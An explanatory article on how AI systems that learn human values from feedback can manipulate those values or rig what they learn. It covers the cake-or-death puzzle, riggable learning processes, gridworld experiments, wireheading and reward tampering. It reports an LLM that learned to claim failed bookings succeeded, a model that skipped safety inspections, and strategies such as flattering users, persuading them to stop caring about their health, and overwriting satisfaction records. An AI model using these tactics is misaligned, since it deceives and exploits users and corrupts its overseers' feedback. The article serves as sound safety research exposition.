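# How AI systems that learn human values can manipulate those values

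## How learning what people want can change what they want

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what people want from their behaviour, answers or feedback so that it can act on it. Chat assistants trained on people's ratings and recommender systems that follow people's clicks both work this way. Unlike most machine learning systems, such as one that learns to recognise cats, a value learner usually acts on the people it is learning about, and its actions can change what they say, do and eventually want. If the system scores higher when people's wants are easy to satisfy, or only look satisfied, it can gain by changing those wants. Value manipulation is a system's influence on people's values, or on the evidence about them, that raises its score without serving those people better.

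### Why systems learn values instead of receiving them

Engineers commonly give a learning system its task through a reward function, which assigns a number to outcomes or courses of action. The system tries to maximize that number, and the rule it uses to choose its actions is called its policy. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature, and one possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Nobody knows how to write a comparable reward function for a good conversation or a good life.

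Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes what happens when people try. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had proposed training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building a powerful system to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares points out that the highest score would go to mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that trip the recogniser. If the designers insist on real humans, the system can drug them. If they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Each patch closes one route and leaves the system maximising the same count. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

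*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an everyday cycle in which a designer writes a simple reward function, the system finds some unintended behaviour that scores well, the designer adds a requirement, and the cycle starts again. This is one reason researchers turned to systems that learn the reward function. Soares compares this approach to image recognition, where it is close to impossible to write a formal definition of a cat in a video stream by hand, but a system can learn to recognise cats from examples.

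A reward function learned from human judgements instead of written by hand is called a reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce outputs that a reward model, fitted to people's judgements, scores highly. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores r of two answers into a predicted choice:

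P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of comparisons, and fitting means adjusting the scores until such predictions match the choices people made. RLHF is now only one of the steps that follow a language model's initial training on web text, but it is still the one used for preferences that are hard to quantify.

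### The loop between the learner and the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

Alice's values, mood and circumstances shape what she orders, what she leaves on the plate and how many stars she gives dinner. The assistant uses this behaviour and feedback as evidence to estimate what she wants, then proposes meals and talks to her about them based on that estimate. The proposals and conversations can affect Alice, who then supplies the next round of evidence.

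Even at the first step of this loop, Alice's star ratings reflect more than her values. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran (2026), collects research in which people's preferences vary with hunger, with how the options are framed, and with whether the experimenter asks them to choose, rate or name a price. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites findings that people rating AI answers judge assertive ones to be more factual than they are and prefer ones that agree with them.

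The last link matters more here, because through it the system helps to produce the signals on which its designers have set it to work, as Kanwal and Tran observe. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, put this link into a mathematical model. In each round a generator offers a user several items, and the user picks one, with items closer to the user's current taste more likely to win. The generator retrains on the picks. The user's taste then moves a fixed fraction β of the way towards the average of what the generator now produces:

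new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the generator's output

If the generator trains only on users' picks, an item with a large enough head start crowds out all the others, and users' tastes settle on that item's features. Mixing in a large enough share of outside data prevents this collapse and leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. In this model, the generator gets no reward for changing users' tastes. However, the model assumes that tastes drift, so the theorems show where such a loop leads but not how fast real people's tastes change.

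*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that personalised assistants treat the preferences they currently infer as the target, so they do not account for changes in what the user wants.

### When the learner has something to gain

A loop of this kind does not by itself give a system a reason to manipulate. That reason arises when the same system both learns the target and is scored by it. Armstrong and colleagues observe that developers typically learn the reward function at one stage and optimise for it at another. When a system does both at once, human feedback becomes something to optimise as well as a source of information. The learning process is riggable if the conclusion the system can expect to reach depends on its own actions.

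A forum post, *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, explains the difference with chocolate bars. An AI that only needs to know what people mean by "chocolate bar" does best by getting the concept right. If its programmers instead tell it to create chocolate bars and leave it to fill in the definition, it does best with whatever definition makes them easiest to create, perhaps any clump of more than one atom. It can still keep the accurate concept under another name for its own use.

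Commenters on the post objected that only a badly designed system would keep its goals separate from its knowledge, and that a machine able to understand language could apply that ability to its instructions. The reply was that connecting the two is not enough, since designers must also make sure that the words in the goal come to mean what they intended. The objection has some force against the chocolate bar example, which today's language models handle without difficulty. It is weaker against the general point, because developers can take a model that understands Alice's request and still train it on her star ratings.

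A made-up example shows how an assistant can gain by changing what Alice wants. Suppose she gives a week of healthy dinners 6 points and a week of burgers 3 while she cares about her health, but would give burgers 9 if she stopped caring. An assistant that does what she asked scores 312 points over a year. An assistant that serves burgers from the start and spends the first four weeks talking her out of her worries scores 12 points in those weeks and 432 in the other 48, for a total of 444. The two strategies are tied after eight weeks, and the second has the higher total from then on. The scoring doesn't take into account what Alice originally asked for.

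Standard RLHF would not reward a campaign of that length. Lambert explains that it scores one response at a time, to a prompt drawn from a fixed dataset, and that the response does not affect which prompt comes next. Training can still reward whatever raises the rating of a single reply. The longer feedback loop can also form outside the training run, when developers collect new ratings from people who have been using the previous version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists this among the standard kinds of feedback loop in machine learning, in which a model's training data come to depend on decisions that followed from its own earlier predictions.

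### Five ways to score better without helping Alice

The simplest way for an assistant to influence the preferences it learns is to choose when to ask about them. Hunger changes what people find desirable in the moment, so an assistant that asks Alice about dinner only when she is hungry will hear that she wants a burger. It brings the burger and she rates it highly. Her answers are sincere, but together they misrepresent what she generally wants because she gave them all when she was hungry.

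The assistant might instead change the record of Alice's satisfaction and leave Alice alone. If it can edit the file that stores this record, no dinner can score higher than writing in the maximum value. This is reward tampering, which means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task. Taking direct control of a reward signal, whether a machine's own or a person's pleasure system, is called wireheading. Soares argues that a sufficiently intelligent system trained through a reward signal would behave as intended only until it could gain decisive control of that signal.

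Flattery can raise the assistant's rating without changing the file. The assistant compliments Alice on her discipline just before it asks for a star rating, and she rates a mediocre week higher than she otherwise would. Carroll and colleagues expect the same pressure in RLHF, where, unless developers take special measures, training may lead a language model to win over its raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

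An AI assistant can change what a person wants by persuading them. In one invented example, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made her original request. Learning about a person also makes them easier to persuade. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for learning individual preferences, concedes that a model of a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could be used to craft the arguments most likely to move that user.

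Finally, the assistant can keep offering the three dishes that have scored best until Alice hardly thinks of any others. Its estimate of what she wants is then nearly always right. If the three dishes are healthy, the assistant has done what she literally asked, and her only loss is the other dishes she might have come to enjoy.

| What the assistant does | Link of the loop it attacks |
|---|---|
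| Asks about food only when Alice is hungry | From her values to the evidence: it picks unrepresentative moments |
| Overwrites its satisfaction reading | From the evidence to the score: the number no longer depends on her |
| Flatters her into a good rating | From her values to the evidence: the rating reflects the compliment |
| Persuades her to stop caring about health | From its actions to her values: it changes what she wants |
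| Narrows her tastes to three dishes | From its actions to her values: it makes them easier to predict |

In an early two-sentence description of the danger, from informal discussion of AI safety, a system learning human values might manipulate them to make them simpler or to gain some other advantage. It might do this through wireheading or by pressing people to feign approval of what it does. The description gave no mechanism, but it listed wrong conclusions about human values as a separate danger, a distinction worth keeping.

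### Honest error and ordinary teaching

A value learner can be badly wrong about people without manipulating anyone. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a program meant to detect tanks hidden among trees. The program did very well on the test pictures but poorly on new ones. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, so it had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Alice's assistant could make a similar mistake if it met her during a week when she had a toothache and concluded that she dislikes raw vegetables. More varied evidence would correct the mistake, and the assistant would have nothing to gain from preventing the correction.

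The same behaviour can be an error or a result of what training rewards. Suppose the assistant always asks Alice at six, when she is hungry, what she wants for dinner. If six is just the default, the bias in her answers is an error. If the assistant tried various times during training and kept six because her answers then were easier to satisfy, the bias exists because training rewarded it, and more training will entrench it.

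A change in Alice's values need not harm her. The assistant might teach her to cook lentils properly, and she might come to love them. Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, citing moral education and public health work on smoking, in which institutions set out to shape what people want. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The lentils and the burgers can produce the same rise in ratings, so the score can't be used to distinguish teaching from manipulation. How to distinguish them is disputed.

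### No intent is needed

An AI system could flatter or persuade people without scheming to, because optimisation can find a strategy that no one, human or machine, had in mind. Soares cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. Run on real hardware, the algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

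Feedback from people can select for manipulation in the same way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model randomly sampled varied replies, and training made the well-rated kinds more likely and the badly rated kinds less likely. The model had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to please users. For instance, when a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, since admitting the error tended to bring a thumbs-down.

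The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers call one of their scenarios unrealistic, so the results are weak evidence of how often deployed assistants behave like this. But they show that random variation and a rating that can be gamed are enough to produce this behavior. In Alice's case, some replies will happen to praise her or play down her worries, and if those replies earn more stars, training will make them more common.

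## How a learner can steer which values it learns

An assistant that asks Alice about dinner only when she is hungry controls the evidence it gets about her values, and therefore what it concludes, without changing the values themselves. A learner can also control the evidence by choosing not to collect it. In *Cake, or death!*, a 2012 forum post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described an agent with a reason to do this. The formal work that followed grew out of the same puzzle.

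### An agent that gains by not asking

The agent in the post thinks it equally likely that its programmer values cakes or deaths, with one point for each cake it gives someone or each death it causes. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask the programmer, without penalty, which view is right. The programmer's answer settles the question, and the agent then acts on it.

Armstrong begins with an agent that scores its options by its present uncertainty. If it doesn't ask, it produces three deaths, each worth half a point in expectation, for a total of 1.5. If it asks, half the time the answer is "cake" and it makes one cake, worth 0.5 by its present values. Otherwise the answer is "death" and it produces three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking therefore averages 1 point, so the agent scores higher by not asking. Its mistake is to rank future actions by its current values even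 though it expects those values to change. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes this as a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, and argues that it motivates agents to manipulate the learning.

An obvious fix is to score each outcome by the values the agent will have when that outcome occurs. A cake made after the programmer says "cake" is then worth 1 point, and three deaths after the programmer says "death" are worth 3. Asking earns an average of 2 points and not asking earns 1.5, so the agent asks.

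But suppose the agent can predict that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1 point, while silence is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values change only when it hears the answer, not when it predicts it. So it stays silent and produces three deaths, even though it already had the information that should have ruled them out.

Armstrong's remedy is to require a learning rule that keeps the agent's expected confidence in each candidate set of values the same whatever it does. Ordinary evidence already meets this condition. A patient who puts the chance of an illness at 30 per cent can't expect a test to raise that estimate on average, because the estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely the result is, must average 30 per cent. A follow-up post, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, shows that under this condition the silent agent gains nothing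 by not asking, because as soon as it can predict the answer "cake", it must already value cake.

A commenter on the original post suggested that the problem was what Armstrong meant by a possible world. Armstrong had treated "the agent doesn't ask" as a separate world, in which the programmer's opinion is missing. If a world also includes what the programmer would say if asked, and that answer is predictably "cake", then the agent is in a cake world whether or not it asks. The later definitions take much the same approach.

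### Learning as a rule from histories to reward functions

Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The full record of actions and observations is a history, h. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, where an environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each action. It starts with a prior ξ, which assigns a probability to every environment it considers possible. A learning process is then any rule that gives the probability of each reward function R once the history is complete:

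P(R | h)

This definition is very permissive because it allows any rule from histories to reward functions. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language companion to the formal work, gives an example that qualifies: an AI writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to maximise, then takes what it reads there as the truth about what to maximise.

The value of a policy is the reward it can expect under whichever reward function it ends up learning:

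value = Σ_h P(h | policy, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

In this formula, the history h determines both the reward R(h) under each reward function R and the probability P(R | h) of that function. An agent can raise the total by performing better or by producing a history that makes reward functions that give higher rewards more likely.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ), which assigns reward functions to environments, reproduces it for every history:

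P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The environment determines which reward function is right, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns, but not which reward function is right.

The definition of unriggable is weaker. Let e(h) be the average of all the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction (a partial history h_m), the expected value of this average is the same for every policy:

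Σ_h P(h | h_m, policy, ξ) × e(h) does not depend on the policy

So an agent with an unriggable process can become more or less certain of its reward function, but no plan of action can tilt the reward function it expects to end up with. If some plan can tilt it, the process is riggable. (Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" in a different sense, for settings in which no policy alters the way a person's own preferences would develop.)

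### The banker, the doctor and the two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The child's learning rule stays the same throughout, and changing only the child's expectations about the parents is enough to move the learning process from one category to another.

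Suppose first that the parents always agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, because there is a fact about which career the family favours and asking either parent will reveal it.

Now suppose the parents make up their minds independently, so that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each career then has an even chance whichever parent the child asks. The child can't change these odds, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because in some families the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child were only discovering a fact, such a family would have one right answer. But asking the mother would make the child certain of banking, and asking the father would make the child certain of medicine, and no fact about the family could make both right. The choice of parent decides the career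 in these families, although the child can't exploit this without knowing who will say what.

Finally, suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, because the child can pick a career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1.

*Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, a later forum post, gives a more extreme example of the problem with letting an AI choose its adviser. The AI can ask any one of 100 people called Harry, who would all answer "cake", or one Gertrude, who would answer "death". With the payoffs of the original puzzle, asking Gertrude is worth 3 points and asking any Harry is worth 1. If the rule is to accept the first answer, it makes no difference how many people would have answered differently.

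### What trained agents did in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents on a version of the example set in a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts with the father one square west, the mother two squares east, money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and reaching the stethoscope earns a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. Each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. Until it asks, its learning rule gives each reward function a probability of one half.

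The researchers compared this standard agent with one whose reward function is fixed by what the mother would say if asked. This counterfactual construction makes any such learning process uninfluenceable. The researchers also stipulated that the mother's answer is correct, so the "correct" values in the table depend on that choice.

| What the parents will say | Standard agent's best policy | Value by its own rule | Value by the correct reward function | Value for the counterfactual agent |
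|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", for certain | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

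In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother and back to hear an answer that was already certain, because its rule counts an answer only once it is in the history. If the agent went straight to the money, the rule would still be split between the two careers, and the money would count for only 4.9. The trip takes five turns when one would be enough, which lowers the reward by 0.4 points under both the banker and the doctor reward functions.

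The agent in the second row refuses to ask for the same reason. Both parents will say "doctor", so asking would leave it with the reward function that gives 1. If it doesn't ask, its own rule still gives the banker reward function half the weight, so it expects half of 10, minus the 0.1 penalty for one turn, which is 4.9. Under the correct reward function, what it collected is worth nothing and its score is −0.1. *Cake, or death!* describes the same problem.

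With independent parents the process is unriggable, and the standard agent neither avoids asking nor asks unnecessarily. Its rule treats the two parents as interchangeable, so it asks the father, who is closer. A round trip to him and on to the right square takes three turns, so the agent expects 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, which brings its average down to 2.45. The counterfactual agent asks the mother instead and averages 5.0, which is 0.2 less than the standard agent expected because the trip is longer. When the parents always agree, treating them as interchangeable is correct, and both agents do equally well.

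These experiments are tiny and their payoffs are invented, so the sizes of the gaps are not estimates of anything real. They add to the algebra by showing that agents can learn these policies by trial and error, without anyone programming them to avoid questions. Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates from repeated attempts how much each action is worth in each situation, and ran it 1,000 times for each set-up.

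### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can go wrong in much worse ways than consulting the nearer parent. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its colour. On heads it plays white and its reward function rewards a white win, and on tails it plays black and its reward function rewards a black win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

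The process passes the test for unriggability because the agent has an even chance of ending up with each reward function whether or not it makes the swap. But after a swap, it is always rewarded when its opponent wins. Losing a game of chess deliberately is far easier than winning one, so the best policy is to make the swap and throw the game.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, describes a less artificial version in which a student called Sandra can influence the deadlines her teacher sets. She gets early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, while the overall proportion of early and late deadlines stays the same. Unriggability constrains only this average, so it doesn't prevent her from changing which projects get which deadlines.

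### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't shift, on average, what it learns about a fact it can't change. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, on an enlarged set of possible environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history. The two processes assign the same value to every policy, so an agent behaves the same way under either.

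The construction for the independent parents shows the drawback of this equivalence. In families where both parents say "banker", the new process uses one and a half times the banker reward function minus half of the doctor one. In families where both say "doctor", it does the reverse. In mixed families, it uses an equal blend of the two. After the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in a banker–banker family or a mixed one, and the average of their two reward functions is exactly the banker function. The same calculation works for every answer. But the "fact" being discovered is now a strange mixture of reward functions, which in a banker–banker family penalises a medical career even though neither parent suggested that.

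This also limits the protection that uninfluenceability offers. The chess process is unriggable, so by the theorem it has an uninfluenceable counterpart, in which the agent still throws the game. The environments added to construct this counterpart include worlds where the coin would land heads if the agent made the swap and tails if it did not. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the enlarged set may need to include "impossible" environments. A designer who relies on the theorem for protection therefore has to check that the facts being learned are about people's wishes, in worlds that could exist.

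The other main theorem concerns riggable processes. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty when another policy is certain to earn more under every reward function the agent might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then earns 10 minus 1 points and becoming a doctor earns only 1, even though asking the father would earn more under either reward function.

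The best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The best policy for a riggable process may not do so either, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can be relabelled so that it does. A relabelling replaces the reward functions attached to the learner's possible conclusions, while the same evidence still separates the same conclusions. The proof uses reward functions chosen to produce the sacrifice, so the theorem doesn't predict that a given riggable system will sacrifice reward. It does mean that nobody can rule this out for a riggable system by looking only at how it learns.

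Sandra is an everyday example. Whatever the deadline turns out to be, her best choice is to start the project today. But if she can get a later deadline by asking "Is it due next week, or the week after?", she will spend today trying to influence her teacher instead.

### The forum bot and the password

A riggable process can look like a factual check. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot guards the private section of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter. It tests that right with a password, "Fidelio". At first it only checks what users type. Its designers then let it approach users with one fixed message requesting the password. The process remains unriggable because the message doesn't affect who knows the password.

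The designers next allow the bot to send any message. Its best policy is now to tell every user the password and then let them all in. Whether a user knows the password was previously a fact about that user, but now it depends on the bot's actions. The post's title compares this to wireheading, although the bot never tampers with the reward signal and every password it records is genuine.

A reader rightly replied that knowing a password was always a poor stand-in for having permission, and that a better measure would be harder to game. But the password worked well as long as users could get it only from the forum's owners, and it stopped working because the bot gained a new ability. A test of someone's wishes can fail in the same way. A question that gets a fair answer on a form may not get one when the system can choose the wording and the conversation leading up to it.

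### What the definitions leave out

*Learning and manipulating learning* also shows, counterintuitively, that a careful method doesn't prevent rigging if the learner can decide whether to finish it. In its example, an AI wants to find out whether people prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the AI asks a guard at random and takes the answer as final, it is using a proper learning process, although half the time it will learn the opposite of the truth. If it first works out which guard is honest, and accepts an answer only once it is sure, the process is riggable. An AI that expects the honest guard to say "cake", but would find death easier to maximise, can stop its enquiries just short of certainty. It could even take control of the honest guard and force him to say "death".

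A learning process can pass these tests and still lead the agent to harm the person. One commenter on the post imagines a reward function that counts how often the human teacher smiles and is fixed from the start, so the agent can't alter it. The process is unriggable, but the agent still has an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The objection is sound, because uninfluenceability only stops the agent from influencing which reward function is chosen. No condition on the learning process alone could protect people from an agent whose reward function rewards changing them.

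Checking that the AI's expected conclusion stays the same also fails to rule out coercion. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a forum exchange about systems that infer their goals from people, includes the example of an AI that forces a person to answer a question at random. The AI's expected conclusion is unchanged, but the answer no longer carries any information about what the person wants. A stricter requirement proposed in the exchange is that the AI's actions must have no causal effect on the values, which holds, for example, if the values are settled before the AI acts.

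Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement has a drawback. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the people who modify it. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Most developers would rather be able to correct mistakes later.

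### Which training arrangements fit the theory

The formal results assume an agent that knows the relevant probabilities and how its learning rule works, and that chooses the policy that does best over the whole interaction, including the learning. Few current systems fit that description exactly. The gridworld agents did no explicit planning, which suggests that agents can steer what they learn under weaker conditions. They needed only enough practice in a setting where their final score depended on the reward function they had learned.

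Shah argues that manipulation doesn't require ambiguity about values either. In his example, Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot assumes that she likes whichever fruit she eats. Apples are easier for the robot to grip. If training scores the robot by its final estimate of her taste, the robot learns to throw away the bananas so that she can eat only an apple. It reaches a true conclusion by rigging the evidence, and would have done the same if she had preferred bananas. Shah thinks this could happen in most reward-learning set-ups of the time "if we had powerful enough optimizers", and blames it on training the agent without also training the rule that updates its beliefs.

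In single-round RLHF, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes it, the reward model finishes training before the policy starts to improve. The policy's responses can therefore exploit the reward model's errors, but they can't change what the reward model learns.

Newer methods again let a policy's outputs affect the reward model that will score its later outputs. In the online version that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each round draws two answers from the current policy, obtains a preference between them, adds it to a dataset, refits the reward model and updates the policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) likewise alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model, so that the reward model keeps up with the policy's changing outputs.

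Whether training rewards the policy for using that influence is a separate matter. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, split the direction in which a fully foresighted policy would improve into two parts:

full improvement = gain under the current reward model + gain from steering the next reward model

Standard algorithms update the policy to increase its reward under the current reward model, and ignore how the policy can steer future reward models through the data it produces. They therefore give the policy no credit for producing data that will lead to higher scores from future reward models, and rigging depends on that credit.

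Dropping the steering part doesn't make the loop safe. Gauthier and colleagues find that the short-sighted policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and that retraining on the resulting data can strengthen the same errors. They recommend putting the steering part back, and report that this prevented the failure in small simulations and with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In their theory, foresight about learning prevents the failure, while in that of Armstrong and colleagues it causes manipulation. The difference seems to lie in the labels. Gauthier and colleagues train their reward model towards a fixed true utility, so the policy can choose which outputs get judged but can't corrupt the judgement. A foresighted policy then avoids overrated outputs because judging them would lower their scores. In the banker example, whatever the parent says becomes the truth, so a foresighted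 learner gains by choosing the parent. Human raters fall somewhere between these two cases.

The theory would more closely fit an assistant that developers train on whole conversations and grade at the end on whether it delivered what the user said she wanted. Such an assistant could get a higher grade by asking Alice "Shall I order the usual, or something quicker?" than by asking an open question, as Sandra does with her deadline. The theory would also fit an agent that keeps its own record of a user's preferences and learns from rewards computed with that record.

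There is little direct evidence about learners refusing to ask. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested a similar behaviour in four language models, which could inspect safety evidence before deciding whether to deploy a system or deploy it without looking. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. When inspection was free and had no further consequences, all four models inspected every time in a selected set of 50 scenarios. When finding a problem would oblige the model to fix it and might delay or cancel the project, OpenAI's o3 inspected only 40 per cent of the time. With the same obligation but no threat of cancellation, it inspected 86 per cent of the time. Under the threat, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still inspected every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspected 90 per cent of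 the time.

So o3 avoided evidence more often when the evidence could make it lose the payoff, like the silent agent in *Cake, or death!* The resemblance is limited, because the models were answering prompts about points, and the evidence concerned whether a product was safe, not what the model should value. Deducting 60 points for looking, with no obligation attached, deterred all four models, so the loss of points alone explains much of the skipping. In the main experiment, the model that classified the explanations for skipping labelled none of them deliberate ignorance. But Tafveez also found that changing how the prompt framed the evidence could alter a decision without appearing in the explanation, so the models' stated reasons don't reliably show why they didn't look.

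## Wireheading of the machine and of the person

The learners in the banker and cake examples influence which reward function they end up with but don't interfere with the reward signal, whereas a wireheading agent takes control of that signal. The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction about brain implants, which drew on experiments with rats.

### From rats to reward signals

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner published experiments in which rats could press a lever to send an electric current into their own brains. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors later saw similar effects in patients treated for mental illness with electrodes in the brain.

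Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* introduced the "wirehead", a person with an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre. Niven's wireheads usually die of self-neglect. His stories also feature the tasp, a device that stimulates another person's pleasure centre from a distance.

A machine that raises its own reward signal is like the rats at the lever, while one that acts on people's pleasure systems because it is rewarded for their contentment is like the owner of a tasp. The two problems need different protections. Locking the file that records Alice's satisfaction would stop her assistant from writing in the maximum value, but not from drugging her, because a drugged Alice might truthfully report that she feels content.

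### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives idealised agents a device called the delusion box. Everything an agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can rewrite the box's program at each step. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can make it show anything without changing the outside world. The box stands for any shortcut by which a capable machine might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

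The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical learner that considers every environment a computer program could generate and chooses the actions with the highest expected score. One variant seeks reward, which it receives as a number from 0 to 1 in its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

The agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Then, per step:

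using the box is worth more than P × 1

not using it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The second line generously assumes that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 in any world without a box. Using the box becomes better at the latest when P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). An agent that would otherwise average 0.5 switches by the time it is 67 per cent sure of the box, and one that would average 0.9 switches by 91 per cent. A higher average reward from the task can delay the switch, but only an average of 1 rules it out.

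Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. A goal-seeking agent scores when its observations show that it has reached its goal, so it has the box display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent scores by guessing its next observation, so it has the box produce something easy to guess. A knowledge-seeking agent scores by ruling out possible explanations of its environment. Only this agent has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time, because it learns nothing about the world from a signal it wrote itself.

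A reward-seeking agent that falsifies its reward can still observe everything else accurately, so it stays able to act. Ring and Orseau's comparison of this behaviour to drug use is therefore misleading for such an agent. When they also allow the environment to alter an agent's code, they find that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its own code intact. Its reward is already at the maximum, and only a change to its code could lower it.

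These arguments concern agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau present them as less rigorous than theorems. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued, before the delusion box was proposed, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so that its users could not train it through that channel.

### Rocks, diamonds and two settings

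Everitt and colleagues classify reward tampering by where the agent interferes. In practice, a reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer that takes in information about the world. An agent can tamper with the function itself by changing its code, its output or the feedback that trains it. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

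An agent can also leave the reward function intact and tamper with its inputs. A self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. The delusion box is another example. If Alice's assistant earns reward through a fixed rule that adds up her stars, it could tamper with the function by rewriting the rule, or with the inputs by submitting stars in her name.

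Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first kind in a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks. Two squares of the grid hold the settings of the reward function, each of which is either +1 or −1:

reward per step = diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area + rock setting × rocks in the goal area

The agent flips a setting by stepping on its square. The settings start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user stands on another square, and if the agent visits the user, the settings change to the correct values. The designers are counting on the agent not to bypass the user or step on the settings, but it can do both.

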